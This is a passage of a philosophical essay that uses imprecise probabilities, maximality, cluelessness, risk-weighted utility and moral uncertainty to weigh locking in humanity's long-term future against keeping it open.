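Viatopia is a form of lock-in if it works. A world whose elections, rights of exit and arms controls will predictably last for millions of years has far fewer possible futures than ours, and its founders will have made some decisions for everyone who comes after them. Finnveden and colleagues described the same kind of arrangement, in which institutions resist every source of change except a few that people endorse.

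It is still very different from fixing a society's religion, its economic system or the use of every galaxy. The options it removes are mostly ways of taking options away from other people, so even someone like Carter, who values freedom as such, could see it as a gain overall. Later people can correct the founders' bad choices about the things left open, but not mistakes in the protected rules. This is a strong reason to keep those rules few and to put an end date on everything else.

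The founders also have to be able to build a viatopia, using much the same machinery that would protect a dogma. If nobody can design guardians that reliably protect openness and do nothing more, the founders may instead create an ordinary lock-in, run by whoever controls the guardians. Temporary measures are therefore safer, though they leave openness less secure.

People in a successful viatopia would still face the original choice. After enough reflection, they may become confident that they know which future is best, and they would then have to decide whether to make it permanent.

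## An open future whose value no one can estimate

People at the end of a long reflection might know which future is best, but people deciding today may not know even roughly how an open future would turn out. Suppose a society can lock in a future worth 60 or stay open, and an open future will be worth either 100 or 0. Its advisers have studied the history of moral change and the dangers of takeovers and competition, but they can say only that the chance of its being worth 100 is between 0.4 and 0.9. The expected value of staying open is therefore between 40 and 90. Staying open is better than locking in if the chance is above 0.6, and the advisers can't tell from the evidence whether it is.

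The society could take the midpoint, 0.65, which makes the open future worth 65, slightly better than locking in. But the advisers have no better grounds for 0.65 than for 0.55, which would reverse the decision. People who think a single number misrepresents this kind of ignorance use a set of probabilities instead, known as *imprecise probabilities*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, these models have a long history and growing support. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, compare the set to a committee whose members want the same things but disagree about the probabilities.

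### Choosing with a divided committee

The choice is easy if every member of the committee expects more from the same option. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, contrast comparing worst expectations, maximality and E-admissibility. All three rules exclude the other options in that case, and all reduce to maximising expected value when the set contains a single probability. The table adds two rules, one that compares best expectations and one that uses a weighted mix of best and worst. Troffaes (2018) also discusses the first of these in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*.

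| Rule | How it applies here | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare worst expectations | 60 against 40 | Lock in |
| Compare best expectations | 60 against 90 | Stay open |
| Give the best expectation a weight *α* and the worst 1 − *α* | 60 against 40 + 50*α* | Stay open if *α* is above 0.4 |
| Maximality: exclude an option only if some other option is better on every probability | Neither is better throughout the range | Either |
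| E-admissibility: allow any option that is best on at least one probability | Lock-in is best below 0.6, openness above it | Either |

A society that compares worst expectations can expect at least 60, whichever committee member is right. But under this rule, only the most pessimistic member's estimate counts. If the range ran from 0.59 to 0.99, the society would still lock in, because 59 is less than 60, even though nearly every member would expect far more from staying open. The result then depends on who gets a seat on the committee. Comparing best expectations has the opposite fault, since one optimist can decide the result.

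The weighted mix, which adapts a proposal the economist Leonid Hurwicz made in 1951, allows for degrees of caution, but the weight is hard to choose. A society that gives the best expectation a weight of 0.4 treats the open future as if its chance of success were 0.6, so people who couldn't choose a probability have to choose something equivalent. The rule also gives odd results when applied to both sides of the same bet. Suppose an insurance policy is worth 100 if the open future fails. The chance of failure is between 0.1 and 0.6, so the rule gives the policy a value of 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 30. Valued separately, the open future and the policy are worth 60 and 30, but together they guarantee 100.

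Bradley and Steele find maximality very plausible because it doesn't require preferences that the evidence doesn't support. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, a forum post, traces the rule to Amartya Sen and calls it a natural generalisation of maximising expected value. The rule still excludes some choices. If the society could lock in 95, it would have to do so, and if it could lock in only 35, it would have to stay open.

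Between those extremes the rule permits either choice, and a series of permitted choices can leave people worse off. Suppose the society plans to lock in a future worth 65 points. It may drop the plan and stay open, since 65 lies within the range. A year later it may lock in a future worth 60. It is then 5 points worse off than under its original plan, though maximality permitted both choices.

E-admissibility is slightly stricter than maximality, which matters for compromises. Suppose that locking in half of the society's arrangements would produce a future worth 70 if openness goes well and 40 if it goes badly. If the chance that openness goes well is 0.6, this compromise is worth 58, while full lock-in and full openness are each worth 60. At every chance in the range, at least one of those two options is better than the compromise, so E-admissibility excludes it. Maximality allows it because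 neither option is better across the whole range. Full lock-in is worse than the compromise if the chance is above about 0.67, and full openness is worse if the chance is below about 0.57.

The case for excluding the compromise is that a lottery would be better. A lottery with a 70 per cent chance of locking in and a 30 per cent chance of staying open is worth 2 points more than the compromise, whatever the chance of success. So if people may settle the matter by drawing lots, maximality excludes the compromise too. But they may well object to deciding humanity's future by lottery, which would give them some reason to keep the compromise as an option.

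Maximality seems the best of these rules for this kind of choice, mainly because the others depend on a number that nobody can justify. It also lets reasons count that are too weak to outweigh a known difference in how well people live. If the evidence permits either option, the society can stay open because the decision belongs partly to later generations. But this works only while the advisers remain this uncertain. If they narrowed the range to between 0.4 and 0.5, the society would have to lock in or find a much stronger reason to stay open.

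### Cluelessness about both options

The philosopher Hilary Greaves gave this kind of ignorance its usual name in her 2016 article *Cluelessness*. Even helping a stranger across the road can change who will be alive in a thousand years, but we have no more reason to expect those distant effects to be good than bad, so we can ignore them. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness*. *Complex cluelessness* is harder to ignore, because we have specific reasons to expect good effects and specific reasons to expect bad ones, and we don't know how to weigh them.

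A choice about lock-in involves both kinds. It will affect which people are born, but that gives us no reason to favour either option. The arguments about moral learning, competition and hostile takeovers do give us reasons, some for lock-in and some against, and these don't cancel out.

G. E. Moore thought we know so little about distant effects that no sensible person would rely on a forecast reaching beyond "a few centuries at most". Tarsney (2020) quotes this remark in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* and gives modern evidence for it. Political and economic experts often forecast little better than chance, and their accuracy falls as they look further ahead. Societies may also be chaotic, so that tiny differences now produce large ones later. It is also hard to find anyone in history who correctly predicted the effects of a choice over centuries.

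This evidence seems to count more heavily against the open future, because nobody can predict what an open society will have become in ten thousand years, whereas the designers of a successful lock-in can predict which institutions will exist. But the designers also have to know how good those institutions are, and if they have made a moral mistake, nobody will correct it. Even a permanent Common-sense utopia might be close to the best feasible future or very far from it, depending on which theory of value is right. The figure of 60 for the locked-in future is therefore very uncertain.

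Neither an open future nor a locked-in one is easier to assess overall. A locked-in future is easier to forecast but harder to evaluate safely, because its value depends on what people believe today. An open society depends less on present moral judgement, provided that later people improve on that judgement.

If both values are uncertain, comparing their ranges can mislead. Suppose the advisers disagree about whether the society's arrangements contain a serious hidden flaw. If there is a flaw, locking in is worth 30 and staying open is worth 40. If there isn't, the values are 80 and 90. The ranges overlap from 40 to 80, yet staying open is 10 points better either way. Maximality therefore requires staying open, because it compares the options under each hypothesis separately. The same method could favour lock-in if the hypotheses were different.

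### How long the choice goes on mattering

Even a choice with large effects may stop making a difference after a few thousand years. Tarsney models this by comparing two ways a philanthropist could spend $1 million. He estimates that giving it to people in extreme poverty would add 3,000 years of healthy life. He assumes that spending it on reducing the risk of extinction would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion, a figure he deliberately set low.

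After those thousand years, *nullifying events* may occur. A catastrophe might destroy a civilisation that the philanthropist had helped to save, or another intelligent species might appear on a planet where humanity had died out. Either way, the state of the world no longer depends on what she did. If such events happen at a constant rate of *k* a year, the chance that none has happened by year *t* is e^(−*kt*). When civilisation stays on Earth and its value per year is constant, the expected benefit of the long-term project is close to:

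(increase in the chance of survival) × (value per year) ÷ *k*

If *k* is 1 in 1,000, the effect counts as much as one that lasted exactly 1,000 years, and if *k* is 1 in a million, it counts as much as one that lasted exactly a million years.

On Tarsney's assumptions, the long-term project is worth more than the cash only if *k* is below about 4 in 100 million. If civilisation instead spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, its resources grow roughly with the cube of time, and the project is worth more if *k* is below about 1 in 5,500. In this version, a tenfold fall in *k* can make the project up to 10,000 times as valuable.

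Tarsney concludes that people who want to influence the far future should look for very stable states whose opposites are also very stable. He suspects that changing a society's institutions or values does less good than preventing extinction, because later people can easily undo such changes, or make them even if we don't. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* replies to such worries that lock-in may soon become possible for values and institutions, so changes to them could last.

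Even if people can't undo a successful lock-in, its advantage over staying open may be temporary, because a society that stays open may later lock in the same arrangements. Suppose locking in now is better by 10 points a year until this happens, and the chance of it happening is 1 in 1,000 each year. The total expected advantage is 10,000 points. If locking in a second arrangement is better by only 1 point a year, but has a 1 in a million chance each year of losing its advantage, the total is 1 million points, a hundred times as much. People comparing possible lock-ins should therefore consider how long the differences would last, as well as how large they would be at first.

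Tarsney mentions another worry, which he calls *Neutral Attractors*. Humanity may survive for millions of years while moving unpredictably between good and bad societies. We could then improve its chance of surviving but not the average quality of its future. This resembles a random walk in values, and if the worry is right, leaving a *good* society open to change has little long-run advantage over leaving a mediocre one open.

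People who are unsure how fast their influence fades should not use a rate in the middle of their range. If the annual rate, *k*, is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, the expected duration is about 500,000 years, nearly all of it from the second possibility. Tarsney shows that small probabilities of low values of *k*, rapid space settlement and very efficient use of each star are enough to make the long-term project billions of times better in expectation than the cash. He is uneasy about this because most of the advantage might come from a combination of assumptions with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸.

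His calculation also uses exact probabilities. If the philanthropist can't rule out that her project would slightly *raise* the risk of extinction, its expected value ranges from hugely negative to hugely positive, and maximality allows her to choose either use of the money. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has argued along these lines that many rankings of good causes no longer hold once we take our ignorance of distant effects seriously. The same problem affects many proposals to lock something in for humanity's benefit.

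### When the odds are known but people dislike risk

Not knowing the odds is different from disliking a gamble whose odds are known. Suppose the advisers agree that the chance of getting 100 is exactly 0.7. The open future's expected value is then 70, and anyone who maximises expected value will choose it over the certain 60. Someone else might still prefer the 60 because a 30 per cent chance of getting nothing seems too high.

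The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory on which this preference can be rational. As Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, explain it, we start with the value of the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of getting at least that much. For outcomes with values *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ ≤ … ≤ *u*ₙ, the *risk-weighted* value is:

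*u*₁ + *r*(chance of at least *u*₂) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + … + *r*(chance of *u*ₙ) × (*u*ₙ − *u*ₙ₋₁)

If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected value. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², people give improvements less weight, and the open future is worth 0 + 0.7² × 100 = 49. They should therefore lock in, and would choose openness only if the chance of success were above about 77 per cent.

Buchak's theory is meant to accommodate a pattern of preferences that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. Campbell-Moore and Salow describe a version in which one of a hundred numbered tickets will be drawn. The last column gives the risk-weighted value with *r*(*p*) = *p*².

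| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 1,000 |
| B | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 | 990 |
| C | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | 12 |
| D | $0 | $2,000 | $0 | 20 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A is safe, and D to C, where neither option is safe. No way of valuing the money makes both preferences consistent with maximising expected value. A and B pay the same on tickets 12–100, and so do C and D, so those tickets shouldn't affect either choice. On the other tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D.

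The theory doesn't favour lock-in as such. The locked-in future, which we have assumed is safe, could contain a moral mistake that nobody will ever correct. Suppose it has a 75 per cent chance of being worth 80 and is otherwise worth 0. Its expected value is still 60, but its risk-weighted value is 0.75² × 80 = 45, so the open future, at 49, is better. People who dislike risk have to decide whether it is riskier to trust their own judgement for ever or to trust their descendants.

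They also need a measure of value that doesn't already include their attitude to risk. Moorhouse and MacAskill define value through gambles, so anyone who used their scale and then squared the probabilities would count the same caution twice. Buchak's formula therefore makes sense here only if the values come from another source, such as adding up people's well-being.

The two problems can also occur together. If the chance of success could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, the open future's risk-weighted value could be anywhere from 16 to 81, and a risk-averse society still needs a rule for dealing with that range.

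### Paying not to learn

People unsure about an open future may want to wait for more information. Good's theorem guarantees that free information does no harm, in expectation, to people who maximise expected value with exact probabilities, but it does not cover people who lack such probabilities.

It can fail for people who follow Buchak's theory. Suppose a society can lock in a future worth 60. If it stays open, there is an 89 per cent chance that little will change and the future will still be worth 60, a 10 per cent chance that it will be worth 120, and a 1 per cent chance that it will be worth 0. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², staying open is worth 0.99² × 60 + 0.1² × 60, or about 59.4, so the society prefers to lock in.

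Now somebody offers to tell its citizens, for free, whether anything important will change. If they learn that nothing will, both options are worth 60 and their choice doesn't matter. If they learn that something will, the chance of 120 rises to 10 in 11 and the open future is worth about 99, so they stay open. Hearing the news therefore leads to the same results as staying open without it, and they value those results at 59.4. Locking in without the news is worth 60, so they prefer that and would give up as much as 0.6 of a point to avoid hearing it.

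Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, explains such cases by the risk of misleading evidence. Here the news that something will change would lead people to stay open, and one time in eleven they would end up with nothing when they could have had 60. For people who maximise expected value, the benefits of looking always make up for this risk, but for people who give extra weight to bad outcomes, they may not.

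The loss in this example is small. Risk aversion makes a bigger difference when waiting has a downside. In the earlier example, a society could lock in 60 or wait to learn whether an alternative was worth 100 or 20, with a 10 per cent risk of disaster in the meantime. Waiting had an expected value of 72. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², waiting is worth only 0.9² × 60 + 0.45² × 40 = 56.7, so the society should lock in at once. The highest risk of disaster at which the society should still wait falls from 25 per cent to about 7 per cent.

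Good's theorem can also fail for people with imprecise probabilities, as Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 2008. Bradley and Steele's example uses two urns of ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A coin toss selects an urn, somebody draws a marble from it, and you can bet that it is black, winning 3 if you are right and losing 1 if you are wrong. The chance of black is exactly one half, so the bet has an expected value of 1 and is worth taking.

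Suppose you can learn which urn the coin selected before deciding whether to bet. That urn might contain anywhere from zero to ten black marbles, so the chance of black now lies anywhere between 0 and 1, and the bet's expected value lies anywhere between −1 and 3. This widening of the range is called *dilation*. If you judge options by their lowest expected value, you will refuse the bet and get 0. Knowing this in advance, you would pay almost 1 not to be told which urn it is.

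A society could be in the same position. Suppose that one of two parties would create a future worth 100 and the other a future worth 0, that nobody knows which is which, and that each is equally likely to win the next election. Before the election, staying open has an expected value of 50, which is better than locking in a future worth 45. But if people compare worst expectations, they will lock in once they know who has won, because the worst expectation of staying open is then 0. They would therefore give up as much as 5 points to decide before the result comes in, even though they would learn nothing useful from it.

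The committee example helps explain the problem. One member, whom Bradley and Steele call Mrs Black, thinks all the black marbles are in the first urn, and her colleague Mr White thinks they are all in the second. If either could choose alone, they would want to know which urn it is, because Mrs Black would accept the bet only if it were the first and Mr White only if it were the second. But both know that the committee will make the choice and will refuse the bet whichever urn it is, so they agree it would be better not to look. People considering a lock-in are often in this position, because others will act on whatever they learn.

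Maximality gives a better result. After learning which urn it is, you may bet or refuse, so you can't say in advance which you would do. Bradley and Steele prove that under maximality it is always permissible to accept free information before choosing. Paying to avoid it is sometimes permissible too, but never required. They argue that no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities can do better, and take this as a reason to accept maximality rather than insist on exact probabilities. Their result removes one objection to waiting, but when a society may either wait or act now, it doesn't guarantee that waiting is better.

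These failures would disappear if people could make a plan and stick to it. A society that could commit to staying open whatever the election result would have no reason to fear learning the result. Campbell-Moore and Salow note that Good's conclusion can be rescued in this way for people who follow Buchak's theory. But the people who plan for the far future won't be the ones who carry out the plan, and binding their successors to it would itself be a kind of lock-in.

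Neth writes in *Rational Aversion to Information* that Good also assumed people are certain they will revise their probabilities correctly when the evidence arrives. Without that certainty, even someone who simply maximises expected value can rationally refuse free, relevant information. Few societies could be certain that their descendants will interpret evidence correctly for centuries.

### Uncertainty about whether permanence is bad in itself

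People may be unsure whether lock-in is bad in itself, as well as what an open or locked-in future would lead to. The arguments that freedom is valuable for its own sake have some force but are not conclusive. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.2 to the view that lock-in is bad in itself, and thinks that if it is, it lowers a society's value by 30 points on the same scale as everything else. The permanent society is then worth 60 if lock-in is not bad in itself and 30 if it is, so its expected value is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 54.

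The six-point deduction changes some decisions. Staying open is now better if the chance of 100 is above 0.54, instead of 0.6. If that chance could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, staying open is better when the best expectation gets a weight above 0.28, instead of 0.4. Maximality still permits either choice, and a society that compares worst expectations will still lock in, since 54 is more than 40. The person who valued the open future at 49 will also lock in. But if that person also squares the probability of the better moral outcome, the value of the permanent society falls to 30 + 0.8² × 30 = 49.2, almost the same as the open future's.

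The problem is the claim that the loss is "30 points on the same scale". A moral theory can rank futures and give the relative sizes of the differences between them. But multiplying all of the theory's values by ten leaves those comparisons unchanged, so nothing within the theory fixes how its points convert into another theory's.

For example, suppose that if lock-in is bad in itself, permanence halves the value of whatever it preserves, so a permanent society otherwise worth 60 is worth 30. We get the figure of 54 if we assume that *open* futures have the same value on both views. But we could instead assume that *locked-in* futures have the same value on both. The permanent society is then worth 60 on either view, and openness doubles a future's value on the view that lock-in is bad in itself. If the chance of 100 is 0.52, the first method gives 54 for locking in and 52 for staying open.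 The second gives 60 for locking in and 0.8 × 52 + 0.2 × 104 = 62.4 for staying open. The two methods lead to opposite choices, although the person's moral views and probabilities are the same.

Views on which more is at stake can also dominate the decision. If someone gives a probability of only 0.02 to a view on which permanence subtracts 3,000 points, that alone reduces the permanent society's expected value from 60 to 0. Tarsney observes that if we put theories on a common scale in whatever way seems sensible for small everyday cases, theories that add up everyone's welfare are likely to outweigh the others when the whole future is at stake. Even slight confidence in a linear axiology could therefore count for more in decisions about lock-in than all the arguments about the final value of freedom.

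One remedy is to rescale each theory so that the gap between the best and worst futures on our list is the same, say 100 points. A view with a probability of 0.02 could then change the comparison between two options by at most 2 points. But this gives a view on which very little is at stake the same influence as a view on which a lot is. The result also depends on which futures we list. Suppose we add a permanent tyranny, which nobody is proposing. On the earlier view that locking in is 30 points worse, the tyranny is worth −200, and on the other view it is worth 0. The range of the first view grows from 100 to 300, so we have to divide all its differences by three. This raises the chance of success needed to justify openness from 0.54 to about 0.58.

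Others reject averaging across moral theories. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend acting on the theory one finds most probable. Someone who does this doesn't need to compare theories on a common scale, and can ignore the view that lock-in is bad in itself if its probability is only 0.2. But small changes in confidence can then have large effects. If the view's probability rose from 0.49 to 0.51, it would go from having no influence to determining the whole decision.

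The need for a common scale is less troubling if permanence in itself makes a society only slightly worse. In the case of the two identical histories, an unused block on change seemed to take away very little when people live equally well, so a loss of 30 points out of 100 looks far too high. If permanence lowered the value by 2 points, even someone certain of that loss would value the permanent society at 58 rather than 60. The final value of openness would then affect the choice only if the chance of a good open future were between 0.58 and 0.6.
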